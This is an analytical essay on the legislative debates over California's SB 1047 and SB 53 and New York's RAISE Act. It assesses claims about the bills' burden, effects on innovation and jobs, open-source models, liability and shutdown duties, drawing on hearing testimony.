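SB 1047 would still have required more than the Seoul commitments. Under those commitments, a company sets its own threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, and faces no legal penalty if it decides wrongly. The bill would have required companies to provide "reasonable assurance", a standard the Attorney General could enforce in court. It would also have required a full shutdown capability and outside audits, neither of which the companies had promised. Wiener's opening statement also listed duties unrelated to safety testing, such as transparent pricing for computing power and a requirement that cloud providers know which customers were buying enough of it to train a huge model.

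Wiener told the committee that the opposition's "fundamental objection" was about liability. He was probably right, but he was also conceding that the law would change something important. Many people would hesitate to sign a contract to do what they promise in public, and their hesitation does not prove that the promise was insincere.

By 2025, the argument about companies' existing commitments fitted the bill better. Wiener told the committee in September that the large companies had all committed to safety steps, and that SB 53 called for them to be transparent about their protocols. Adam Billen of Encode said it would be the first legislation to hold them to their promises. Gounardes's office made the same case in its June statement, noting that many companies had volunteered to write safety plans but no law required them to.

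### Three stricter options

In June 2024 Wiener repeatedly mentioned what he had left out of SB 1047. He said people working in AI had pushed him to go further, and he named three measures he had refused.

- **Licensing.** A developer would need the government's permission before building or releasing a powerful model, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine. Wiener said he had "politely said no".
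- **Strict liability.** A developer would have to pay for harm its model caused even if it had acted reasonably. Under the more common standard of negligence, the injured person has to show that the developer was careless.
- **A private right of action.** Anyone harmed could sue a developer for breaking the new law. SB 1047 gave that power only to the Attorney General.

These were real concessions, because a licensing office could hold up a model for months. Under SB 1047, the developer would assess its own model and could release it as soon as it was satisfied. Wiener was right that companies would not need permission, but when he said the bill was "simply asking for a safety evaluation", he left out its ban on releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

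He also described the Attorney General's power too narrowly when he told Jacqui Irwin that the state could sue only if a catastrophe had happened and the developer had not done the evaluation. In February his office had said that the Attorney General could also act when a developer's negligence posed "an imminent threat to public safety", and the Los Angeles Times described a similar power in the version that passed in August.

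On private lawsuits, Wiener argued that the bill's liability was "dramatically narrower" than what developers already faced. He said someone injured by a misused model could already try to sue under ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for harm, but admitted that the courts had not settled whether such a case would succeed. Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice chair, asked whether the bill would stop those other suits. "No, it does not," Wiener replied. His comparison was accurate for the new provision alone, but SB 1047 would have added to developers' legal exposure because they would have faced both kinds of lawsuit.

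How heavy a bill looks depends on whether it is compared with licensing and strict liability or with having no law. Bauer-Kahan proposed a more useful benchmark, the European Union's AI Act. She believed it would require significantly more of companies selling in Europe than Wiener's SB 1047 would. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce had heard that SB 1047 went further in some respects but said the Chamber had not had time to compare the two, and the committee voted without resolving the question.

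### How the committee took it

Patterson was sceptical that the bill was "light touch". "Nobody else has described it to me quite that way," he told Wiener. The day before, he had seen people outside his office trying to work out what the latest amendments meant. He did not think Wiener's aim was "crazy", and he doubted that Congress would ever act, but he wanted to hear from the affected companies before accepting Wiener's account of the burden.

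Bauer-Kahan's objection is more telling because she supported the bill. She said she didn't know that she would use the words "light touch", and offered "reasonable" instead. A large burden can be reasonable if the danger justifies it, so calling the bill reasonable gives legislators cause to weigh the burden against the danger, while "light touch" implies there is little to weigh.

Kagan, one of Wiener's own witnesses, had already undermined the phrase "light touch". In his testimony he listed the opponents' complaints, including that California needed "a lighter touch bill". He disagreed, but his argument was that companies could comply.

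Daylami made the most substantial challenge, telling the committee that what supporters presented as a simple assessment worked as "a roundabout regulation of the technology itself". Her main example was the shutdown duty, which she said could disable harmless products that other businesses had built on a model. Bauer-Kahan pointed out that the committee had limited the duty to models still under the developer's control. That protected people who had downloaded a copy, but it did not answer Daylami's example, because a full shutdown of the model would still stop a product such as a hospital scheduling tool that runs on the developer's servers.

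Daylami was right that the duty went beyond an assessment, since a developer could not meet it by running tests and writing up the results. It is less clear whether the duty would have been expensive, and nobody at the hearing estimated the cost.

"Common sense" met less direct resistance, but the way members handled the bills casts doubt on it. In July 2025 Irwin said that the staff analysis of SB 53 was 53 pages long, which she thought was a record, and that the committee had had about a week to digest the material. Alexandra Macedo, a Republican who had backed the bill in another committee, withheld her vote that day and asked to be included in further talks. Common sense may be enough to decide that a company should check whether its product helps people make nerve gas, but it doesn't help decide whether the law should apply at 10^26 operations. Opponents also claimed good sense for their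 side. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, told Fortune that there were "sensible proposals" for regulating AI and that SB 1047 was not among them.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

Wiener called both SB 1047 and SB 53 "light touch". But the duties in SB 53 were very different from those in the June 2024 text of SB 1047, the version analyzed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

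| | SB 1047, June 2024 text | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer builds in a full shutdown for models it controls | No such duty |
| Release | Ban on release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No ban |
| Liability | Attorney General can sue over harm from a model; ordinary tort suits continue | No new liability for harm; Attorney General enforces the transparency duties |
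| Outside audit | Compulsory from 2028 | Not compulsory |
| Publication | Developer certifies compliance to a new state office, which publishes incident reports | Large developer publishes its safety framework; reports on unreleased models go to the state in confidence |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

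The two bills differ most in their penalties. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. Under SB 53, a company with $500 million in annual revenue, just large enough for the fuller duties to apply, risks a fine of $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of that revenue.

"Light touch" is therefore a fair description of SB 53 but not of SB 1047. Wiener came close to agreeing at the July 2025 hearing, which CalMatters also transcribed. He said that the previous year's bill "was definitely a big bill", though smaller than some people had thought. He described that bill as requiring safety testing and liability, and called SB 53 "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill". Bauer-Kahan explained the difference by saying that companies would write their own safety protocols, publish them,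 and then have to follow them.

The opposition's complaints changed accordingly. In June 2024 Daylami was in "strong opposition", mainly because of liability and the shutdown duty. In July 2025 she was "opposed unless amended", and worried that publishing detailed protocols would help attackers and that companies might be punished for good-faith mistakes in their paperwork. She also objected to the draft's audit requirement, saying it would create a "cottage industry" of auditors who understood the technology less well than its developers.

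Wiener then lightened the bill further. The enacted version does not require an audit. By September, according to CalMatters' transcript, he had also removed the Attorney General's power to issue regulations and made the risk assessments of unreleased models confidential. The revenue threshold for the fuller duties had risen from $100 million to $500 million.

SB 53's "light touch" has drawbacks that the phrase does not convey. Each company writes its own protocol, so a company that meets an easy standard faces less legal risk than one that falls short of a demanding standard. The state and the public can read the published protocol and complain that it is weak, but SB 53 does not let anyone sue over a model's danger, as SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General do.

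### Seat belts and airbags

McKay reported in *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* that Gounardes used an everyday comparison on the New York Senate floor. He asked, "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?"

The official transcript does not support McKay's account. The New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025) records that on 12 June the Senate called the roll on the RAISE Act without debate, and that Gounardes then rose to explain his vote. Nobody else spoke on the bill, which passed by 58 votes to 1, with Senator Cooney against. Gounardes said the head of Anthropic had asked government to require "guardrails", but he did not mention seat belts or airbags. The line about those comes from a statement his office issued that day, so it was publicity rather than part of the floor proceedings. McKay's article also lists a yearly independent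 audit among the bill's requirements, which is doubtful because Daylami told California legislators a month after the vote that the version New York passed had none.

The seat belt comparison works in some ways. Seat belts do not stop people driving, and they protect against accidents that most drivers will never have. Carmakers also offered them before the federal government required them in new cars in 1968, which supports the argument for turning voluntary precautions into law.

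The history of seat belts is no precedent for Gounardes's RAISE Act, though his proposal may have been wise. Seat belt laws require a specific device, which engineers can test by crashing a car. The RAISE Act had no equivalent device to prescribe. The text as introduced, published by the New York State Senate, told developers to describe their testing procedures in detail and left them to design the tests. Regulators also had decades of road deaths to learn from before they acted, while Gounardes wanted a law before the first AI catastrophe.

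The comparison to a child in the back seat is also misleading, because a seat belt protects the person using the car, while the RAISE Act was meant to protect everyone else from a weapon or a crime that a model made possible. Gounardes asked in his statement why parents would let children use powerful AI without safeguards, but on the floor he told senators that he was not talking about "your chatbots" or about asking ChatGPT a question, which is how a child would normally use AI.

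The seat belt comparison also made the June 2025 bill sound milder than it was. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists a ban on deploying models that pose a risk of critical harm. The equivalent for cars would be a ban on selling unsafe models, which is much stricter than a seat belt rule. The amended Act, which takes effect in 2027, is closer to SB 53. A similar car law would require each manufacturer to publish its own safety plan but let it decide whether to include seat belts.

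## The argument that the bills would stifle innovation and drive away jobs

Opponents of SB 1047 and SB 53 repeatedly warned that the bills would stifle innovation. They used the phrase for three different predictions: that compliance would slow research at the largest laboratories, that the burden would reach small firms building on those laboratories' models, and that companies would move their work to other states. Speakers often combined them. In June 2024, for example, Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce warned of severe consequences for innovation, startups and the economy. Each prediction needs its own evidence, because a rule could delay a new model by a month without causing any company to move work out of state.

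### Research at the large laboratories

A safety law slows a lab only if it requires enough additional time or money to change what the lab builds. Senator Scott Wiener argued that the spending would not be new because the large companies had already promised to test their models.

When Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked about the tests at the June hearing, Chris Painter of METR gave the only figures. According to CalMatters' transcript, he said the tests would take "single-digit weeks" and cost from hundreds of thousands of dollars to single-digit millions. For a $100 million training run, that would be from about 0.2 percent of the training cost ($200,000) to about 9 percent ($9 million). The share would usually have been smaller, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. If the same tests sufficed for a $1 billion model, even $9 million would be less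 than 1 percent.

These figures helped Wiener, but Painter's estimate covered only the time needed to get early evidence that a model lacked a hazardous capability, which is the easier case. If the tests found such a capability, the developer would have to design safeguards and test those too, and under the June text it could not release the model while an unreasonable risk remained. Nobody at the hearing estimated what that would cost. Painter also limited his time estimate to the models that existed then.

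Daylami's main worry was liability, which low testing costs do not address. She argued that making developers answer for what other people did with their models "significantly reduces incentives to innovate large models". For a model that only just qualified, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $10 million, close to the top of Painter's range for testing costs, and the maximum for a later one would have been $30 million. Those sums seem unlikely to deter a company that can spend $100 million on one training run.

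Damages after a disaster could be far larger, but as Wiener pointed out, developers already risked being sued for those. The bill would therefore have changed a company's plans only if it made losing such a case considerably more likely. Daylami did not try to show that it would, but she had only two minutes to speak.

Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice chair, said that if California had regulated technology then as it does now, the web might not have advanced as far, though he knew this was not Wiener's intent. He was arguing that legislators can picture the accident they hope to prevent but not the inventions they might lose. That is a reason for caution about any rule on any new technology, so it is little help in judging this one. SB 1047 would also have left alone small, cheap experiments like those the web grew from. And the internet is an awkward example for someone worried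 about government involvement, because it began as a research network that the federal government paid for.

In September 2025, Diane Dixon, Patterson's successor as vice chair, asked "how do we know that we will not stifle innovation?", according to CalMatters' transcript. She had just wondered aloud whether the question was rhetorical. Nobody could know in advance, and SB 53 does little to help anyone find out later. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for the Assembly floor, says that the Department of Technology will advise legislators on adjusting the law's scope as the technology advances, which is a different task from measuring whether the law has slowed anyone down.

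### Small firms that build on large models

The founder of the San Diego weather company made the fullest case for small business at the June 2024 hearing. His firm forecasts thousands of microclimates for farmers, wineries and conservation groups. He conceded that SB 1047 would not cover its current model, but he worried that rules for the most powerful models would "trickle down". He said investment in those models would fall, so firms like his would have less to build on, and they might lose a model altogether if somebody else's misuse led to a shutdown.

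The bill would harm a small firm in this way only if the large developer raised its prices or withdrew its model, and the small firm had no good substitute. When he presented the bill, Wiener had told the committee that it applied only to models costing at least $100 million to train, and that talk of it sweeping in "tiny startups" was inaccurate. He was right about the threshold, and the founder did not dispute it, but a firm exempt from the bill could still be harmed by its effects on a supplier.

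Painter's figures are a better answer, because even $9 million of testing, spread across the thousands of businesses that might pay for a popular model, would add little to each one's costs. The fear of a shutdown is harder to dismiss, because the committee had kept the shutdown duty for models still under the developer's control.

The founder weakened his own case when Irwin asked what would happen if development slowed. He said that a forecast used to prevent forest fires could also tell an arsonist which day was driest, and that he would be liable. He could imagine spending $100 million on training over the life of his company. But the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of training a single model, and that training also had to use more than 10^26 operations. Below those limits, his firm would have had no duty under SB 1047 to anticipate such misuse.

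Startups took both sides. At a Senate committee hearing on 23 April 2024, which CalMatters transcribed, Wiener said that a startup called Imbue would be subject to the bill and supported it without reservation. Ben Golombek, also of the Chamber, said at the same hearing that many of its nearly 15,000 members were small businesses and that the cost of compliance would discourage innovation. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that more than 140 companies signed a letter against the bill from Y Combinator, which invests in young technology companies. The letter, which is lobbying rather than testimony, shows that many startups were worried but not that the bill would have cost them anything.

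Andrew Ng made a stronger argument outside the legislature. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, he asks whether startups should spend their money on writing code or on lawyers, auditors and consultants who can "clarify legal ambiguity". His argument applies even to startups the law wouldn't cover, as long as they are unsure whether it does. Startups had more to be unsure about by the end of August 2024, when CalMatters reported that the bill also covered companies spending $10 million to modify a powerful model.

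Legal advice about SB 53 gives Ng some support. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) tells companies that develop *or deploy* frontier models to do a "threshold analysis" of whether the law applies to them. That analysis should be short for a small company that has trained no model using anywhere near 10^26 operations, and lawyers who write such guides have an interest in selling the work. Still, two weeks after the law took effect, DeWolf, Osborn and Breese (2026) likewise predicted in *Calif. AI Law Will Have Ripple Effect On Emerging Cos* that it would affect young companies.

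By July 2025 the complaint about small firms had partly reversed. According to CalMatters, Daylami objected that SB 53 was based on the size of the developer rather than the risk of the model, and that small entities could build on models as capable as a large company's. Dixon worried about smaller companies that might raise a billion dollars and do as they liked. In September she pointed out that a dangerous developer with less than $500 million in revenue would be "under the radar". Wiener said the bill gave startups simpler duties because they lacked the resources of a Google or a Meta.

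Satisfying both complaints is difficult because any exemption that spares small firms will also spare some with capable models. The Chamber can reply that it was consistent, since in both years it wanted duties to depend on a model's risk. But a purely risk-based law would require firms of every size to assess their models' risk, so startups would need the lawyers and consultants Ng wanted them to avoid.

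### Moving to another state

Daylami introduced the relocation argument in June 2024, in her answer to Irwin's question about slower development. She said a business deciding where to develop AI could choose California or "states next door that don't have these regulations".

Wiener called the argument that companies would leave California "a little bit of a red herring" because SB 1047, like the state's privacy law, would apply to companies doing business in California, wherever they built their models. On his account, a laboratory that moved to Reno but kept its Californian customers would have had the same duties.

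A company would have had to give up its Californian customers to escape the bill. At the September 2025 hearing, Patterson raised the opposite worry, that California's law would not bind people who were outside the state and perhaps did no business there. Wiener answered that, as far as he knew, all the large developers did business in California, which had the fourth or fifth largest economy in the world. The law's reach is limited in the way Patterson described, but that limit gives a company with millions of Californian users no reason to leave.

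The relocation argument is still plausible in a weaker form, because executives may take one strict law as a sign that others will follow and open their next office elsewhere. Irwin, a Democrat, said in July 2025 that she had not voted for SB 1047 partly because of the balance between safety and "driving out innovation". Alexandra Macedo, a Republican who had toured the Bay Area's technology companies, spoke of "supporting them and keeping them there", and thought Wiener wanted the same. Neither explained why a law that applies to developers wherever they are based would make them move.

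Outside the hearings, Wiener called the argument "tired". CalMatters reports him saying that people had made the same predictions about California's data privacy and net neutrality laws in 2018, and that those predictions had not come true. The privacy law is a fair comparison because it too applies to companies with customers in California, wherever the companies are based. The net neutrality law is a poor one because internet providers need cables where their customers are and cannot move them to another state.

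### "Pro safety and pro innovation"

Wiener, like his opponents, appealed to innovation. SB 1047's formal title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. He told senators in April 2024 that it was "a pro safety and pro innovation Bill", and in June the first purpose he gave for it was to support competition and innovation.

Supporters argued that safety rules would help the industry. Wiener said in April that people would not widely adopt a technology unless they trusted it. Answering Dixon's question in 2025, he said that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, a strong reaction could lead to "the squelching of innovation". Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who co-founded the company behind what became Google Docs, told the July 2025 hearing that innovation depended on information. He said that because the people building AI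 understood it so poorly, the bill's reporting requirements would let the industry proceed with confidence.

Wiener's argument about a backlash is the most persuasive of these because it gives even a legislator who cares only about growth a reason to vote for the bill, but it holds only if the bill makes a disaster less likely. A company could publish a weak safety plan under SB 53, follow it, and still cause the accident that produces the backlash.

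Scott Wilk, a Republican, accepted the trade-off between safety and innovation that Wiener kept denying. Explaining in April 2024 why he would vote for SB 1047, Wilk said that much of the subject was over many senators' heads, but that he had been reading about AI and would "rather err on the side of safety than innovation". He had evidently decided that the bill was worth some lost innovation, which is a more straightforward position than promising that none would be lost.

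### CalCompute

Supporters' most concrete offer to innovators was CalCompute, a proposed public cluster of the specialised chips that AI research requires. These chips are so expensive that a few companies own most of them. Arguing for the cluster in April 2024, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said that Stanford's main AI laboratory had 68 chips of its own, while Meta planned to buy 350,000. In July 2025 she said that Stanford had 300 and Microsoft had 1.8 million.

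Olle argued that whoever controls the chips decides which research happens, so useful work with no commercial return goes undone. New York's equivalent, Empire AI, already had more than 200 researchers working on subjects such as climate models and cancer diagnosis. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in July 2025 that it took a billion dollars to "get into the game", and that more competition would help keep people safe. Her claim about safety is debatable, because more competitors can also mean more pressure to release models early, and other supporters warned about that sort of race in the same debates.

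CalCompute was popular even with the bill's opponents. In July 2025 Robert Singleton of Chamber of Progress told the committee, "We love CalCompute but remain opposed to the rest of the bill." The bill also lost support in the Senate after Wiener added the safety duties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes an early version that contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protections. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May 2025, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature (2025). It approved the final text, which included the safety duties, 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The vote counts do not show why each of the eight senators voted no, but the safety duties were the largest change to the bill between the two votes.

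Singleton's remark also shows a weakness in how supporters used CalCompute. It made the whole package better for innovation, but that did not rebut the charge that the safety duties were bad for innovation. A public cluster might help university researchers a great deal, but it would not make up for a delayed model at OpenAI or Meta, and a legislature could build one without passing any safety rules.

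SB 53 set up a consortium to develop a framework for a computing cluster, CalCompute, but did not build the cluster itself. The Assembly floor analysis says that even the consortium's work depended on the legislature providing money. Economic Security California Action's press release *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) described the bill less carefully, as "creating CalCompute", and said this ensured that researchers and startups could get the computing power they needed. Wiener told the September hearing that more than one Californian campus had asked to host the cluster. Until someone funds it, its benefit to innovation is hypothetical, as is the harm that opponents predicted from the safety duties.

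### Jobs lost to regulation and jobs lost to AI

A law could reduce employment by driving employers away or discouraging them from hiring, while AI could reduce it by doing the work itself. Legislators might care about both, but the remedies conflict, since slowing AI down might protect a clerk's job and threaten an engineer's.

Opponents said little about jobs in the hearings. At the April 23 hearing on SB 1047 and the Assembly privacy committee's three hearings on the two bills, they talked about innovation, investment, startups and the economy, but none of them estimated job losses or used the word "jobs" in that sense. Meta made the claim explicitly in a written statement after SB 1047 passed, saying that the bill would "hurt business growth and job creation", according to CalMatters. Meta gave no estimate there, and legislators could not ask for one because it was a press statement.

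Wiener was the one who raised jobs lost to AI. In July 2025, explaining to Dixon why legislation was urgent, he said that job losses were "in some ways" the hardest issue. Technology had always changed how people worked, he said, but the change had "never happened at this speed". He did not claim that SB 53 would help, and it would not have, because the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk" covers deaths, serious injuries and property damage, but not job losses.

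Unions backed both bills but gave no reasons at the hearings. Kimberly Rosenberger of the Service Employees International Union registered support for SB 1047 in June 2024, and Ivan Fernandez of the California Labor Federation gave his name, organisation and position on SB 53 in July 2025. The committee's rules allowed them no more than that. SB 53's whistleblower protections are a likelier reason for union support than fear of automation. They are part of the state's Labor Code and protect employees who report danger, which is a usual concern of unions.

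### After SB 53 took effect

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, so some of the predictions can now be roughly checked. The large Californian laboratories did not visibly slow down, and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models grew sharply during the year. The laboratories might have moved even faster without the law, and there is no way to test that, but they do not appear to have been stifled.

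Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supported SB 1047, predicted in August 2024 that AI progress in California would keep accelerating if the bill became law. The governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction couldn't be tested. The same prediction seems to have held so far under SB 53, which is much lighter.

The figures on employment are worse for California, but they do not show that SB 53 is the cause. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that had registered opposition to SB 1047, reports in *AI and California's Future* (2026) that the state's technology sector has lost jobs since mid-2022. California had 43 percent of all US technology layoffs in 2025, or about 73,500 jobs, while Texas led the states in technology job growth in 2024. The report adds that Arizona and Nevada, two of Daylami's "states next door", are trying to attract AI companies with lower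 costs and lighter rules.

All of these losses came before SB 53 took effect, and they began about a year and a half before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Fear of future regulation could have contributed to the later losses, but it does not explain well why the decline started in 2022. The layoff figures also cover the whole technology sector, not just the few companies that train frontier models. California has so many technology workers that it would have a large share of the layoffs in any bad year. The figures would support the relocation argument only if they included evidence that frontier developers moved staff out of the state faster after January 2026 than before. There appears to be no documented case of a frontier developer leaving California because of SB 53.

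SB 53's first year is a fair test of opponents' claims about that law, but a weak test of their claims about SB 1047, because SB 53 lacks the liability and shutdown provisions that Daylami had most objected to. Illinois will provide a somewhat harder test from 2028, when large developers have to start paying for outside audits.

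## Open-source models and the charge of regulating mathematics

SB 1047's liability and shutdown rules were hardest to apply to open-source models. Anyone may download such a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, then modify them and run the model on their own machines. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can see how customers use the model, close their accounts and switch the model off. Once a company publishes its weights, it cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them.

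Legislators who want to hold someone responsible for a disaster caused with an open-source model face a difficult choice between the person who misused it and the developer. The person who misused it may be abroad, have no money or be impossible to find. The developer is easy to find but may have had nothing to do with that copy of the model since releasing it. SB 1047 placed its duties on the developer.

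### The Chamber of Commerce's argument

Opponents argued that the bill would make developers answerable for what strangers do with their models, even though developers cannot foresee every use. They said developers would therefore stop publishing models, and the small firms and researchers who rely on free ones would lose them.

CalChamber (2024) made this case in an April lobbying letter, arguing that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm". It also argued that the bill's duty to report safety incidents was incompatible with open source because a developer would have to monitor every downstream use. On 23 April the Chamber's Ben Golombek told senators, according to CalMatters, that developers would be liable even when third parties "jailbreak" a model (get it to ignore its safeguards). In June Ronak Daylami said that the downstream liability alone made it "significantly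 risky" to develop AI in California.

The first step is true, but the bill covered only a few kinds of very large harm. A developer can test whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent without guessing who might ask for it.

The objection to the reporting requirement is weaker. By the Chamber's account, a developer had to report only after it learned of an incident or of facts pointing to one. A developer that couldn't see how people used its model would therefore have had less to report. The drawback was for the state, which would have heard little about incidents involving open models.

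The second step, that the bill made developers answerable for other people's crimes, was the main legal dispute.

### The hearing of 2 July 2024

In the fullest exchange on liability, Laura Bennett, speaking for the Chamber, compared SB 1047 to a law on engines (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024). Under such a law, makers of engines above a certain horsepower would have to certify that nobody could use one to build an unreasonably dangerous car. They would also be automatically liable for any harm, even if the engine had no defect and someone else had built the car.

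Senator Scott Wiener replied that the bill did not require a guarantee. He was right about the text, which called for "reasonable assurance" and said that this did not mean full or practical certainty. A developer would have been liable under the bill only if the Attorney General showed that it had broken one of the bill's rules.

Wiener used the same comparison in reply. Someone who deliberately crashes a plane into a building is responsible for the crime, he said, but the law still makes the manufacturer follow safety procedures when designing the plane. He did not address the fact that most rules on aircraft design guard against accidents, whereas SB 1047 was largely about deliberate misuse. Some aircraft rules do guard against deliberate attacks, such as the American requirement for reinforced cockpit doors after the hijackings of September 2001. But the regulators knew exactly which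 attack they were trying to stop, and the doors did not make planes less useful to passengers.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor whose laboratory builds widely used open-source AI software, also testified against the bill. He predicted that it would discourage Californians from building open models and that users would turn to foreign ones. Damon Connolly, a Democrat, asked the opponents whether the state should rely on voluntary promises when the harm might be catastrophic. Stoica answered that the bill addressed "hypothetical risks" with hypothetical tests. He wanted the state to pay for research into how models work and to publish good tests. He said companies would then compete to do well on them, and outsiders could run any test a company refused to run.

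This proposal suits open models particularly well because any outsider can download and examine them. But if an outsider discovers that a published model gives real help with a biological weapon, the discovery comes too late, because people already have copies.

The committee's chair, Ash Kalra, asked Wiener about a developer's liability after it released a model as open source. Wiener said that anyone harmed could already sue an open-source developer, and that Meta, the largest such developer he knew of, had promised to do the safety testing. He also described two changes he had made for the open-source community. Developers would not have to be able to shut down models they no longer possessed, and they would not be responsible for a model that someone else had retrained past a certain threshold. Kalra seconded the bill and later said that it struck "the appropriate balance".

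### What the amendments settled

Before June 2024, the shutdown duty covered every copy on computers controlled by the developer or by anyone operating a large computing cluster, so it could have reached a downloaded copy that a stranger was running on rented machines. The Chamber called the bill's exception for certain licences unnecessarily hard to interpret. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the definition in June, and Wiener amended the bill again in August. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide, explains the August text.

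| | Before June 2024 | June text | August text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown must cover | Copies on machines controlled by the developer or a cluster operator | Training, the model, and copies the developer controls | Training, and models and copies the developer controls |
| Someone who retrains a model takes over responsibility if they use | More than 25 percent of the original computing | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million |
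| Developer's standard for preventing critical harm | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out in a letter to Wiener that the phrase "controlled by a developer" in the June text applied only to copies and modified versions, and concluded that the original model had to have a shutdown switch wherever it was. This was a strained reading, because the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a "derivative", so the phrase applied to downloaded copies too. The August text removed the doubt, and the summary explicitly excludes published weights outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty.

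Andreessen Horowitz also compared a shutdown switch to an encryption backdoor, a deliberate weakness that criminals can exploit as easily as the authorities. But the committee's staff had explained that developers could build the shutdown into the hardware running a model, without altering the model itself. A company can cut the power to its own servers without adding a backdoor to its software. The amendments therefore answered the open-source objection to shutdown.

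They did much less about retraining. Fine-tuning, the additional training of a finished model, needs far less computing than the original training. Under the June text, responsibility passed to someone who fine-tuned a model only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, that is nearly a third of the original computing. Below that threshold, the original developer stayed responsible for keeping the model safe, and the committee's staff wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

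They illustrated the problem with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. OpenAI says that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth as much text. Such a change need not be dangerous, but a stranger could clearly alter a model a great deal while staying far below the threshold. The committee's solution was to let a state agency adjust the threshold from 2027.

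Under the threshold added in August, people who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model would have had no duties under the bill. The company that had published the model would still have had to allow in its tests for the possibility that someone would modify the model to make it more dangerous.

The most serious objection remained, which was that open-source developers would find the bill harder to comply with. The bill banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, including risk from modified versions such as copies with their safeguards removed. A company with a private model could meet that standard partly by watching for suspicious requests and blocking the people who made them. An open-source developer would have had to show that the weights were safe enough no matter who used them.

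THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes a critic who thought the bill was meant to "freeze open source AI development at the 2024 level". No openly available model had yet reached the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the bill would not have applied to existing open models. It would have frozen open-source development only if no later model above the threshold could pass the test for open release.

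Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, came close to saying that this was an acceptable tradeoff. In June she said that open-source models carried serious risks but were also important for competition. She accepted that developers could not control a model after release, but expected them to test it first. In her view, a developer should not publish a model that becomes a weapon once someone removes its safeguards. The disagreement depends on how dangerous the next open models will be and how much good they will do, so better drafting could not have settled it.

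### Who could sue, and for what

Wiener also told the Judiciary Committee that the Attorney General, the only person who could sue under the bill, lacked the capacity to "run around suing everyone". He noted that the office had filed very few housing cases and had chosen the most extreme ones. This was a good answer to fears of frequent petty claims, but it is less reassuring to a developer worried about a disaster, which is the kind of case an Attorney General would choose. Joe Patterson, a Republican who favoured testing, still thought that the penalties might be "heavy handed".

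Wiener again pointed to the wider tort claims that developers already faced. If companies publish models despite that risk, a narrower risk should not stop them. But the strength of this argument depends on how often such claims would succeed, which the courts had not settled. A company may reasonably worry more about a new statute that spells out its duties than about a lawsuit it expects to win.

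The Chamber's fear had some basis in the way courts divide damages. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, so a rich developer could have to pay for damage done mostly by an attacker with no money. In April Wiener removed a clause on joint and several liability from the bill, but he told senators he did so only because existing law already provided for it.

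Andreessen Horowitz disputed his account of tort law. The firm argued in its letter that contracts govern most software use and that courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses in such cases. That may protect a developer from a disappointed customer, but someone injured in an attack on a power station has no contract with the developer and has suffered more than a financial loss. The firm was more convincing when it argued that the bill's remedies went beyond tort law. The Attorney General could seek fines based on the cost of a model and ask a court to order its deletion, although deletion would not have removed copies that other people had already downloaded.

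The August amendments considerably weakened the second step of the opponents' argument. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and excluded harms that the developer's own actions had not caused or materially enabled. According to the summary, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's model. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* reports that Wiener also dropped the penalty of perjury for false compliance statements. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* reports that opponents still argued, around the time of the Assembly vote, that fear of liability would discourage companies from releasing open-source tools.

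### "Linear algebra"

At the June 2024 hearing Josh Hoover, a Republican, asked opponents what a better balance would look like. The founder of the San Diego weather-forecasting company replied, according to CalMatters, that the bill put limits on "linear algebra that you teach in high school". Linear algebra is the mathematics of lists and tables of numbers, and an AI model works largely by multiplying very large ones. The founder said that the state already had laws against fraud, impersonation and cybercrime, and that it should punish people who used mathematics to do harm rather than restrict the mathematics itself.

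Others made the same argument without referring to mathematics. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup, said in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) that practical laws would deal with uses such as cloning a parent's voice for a scam. Andreessen Horowitz noted that federal law already bans biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

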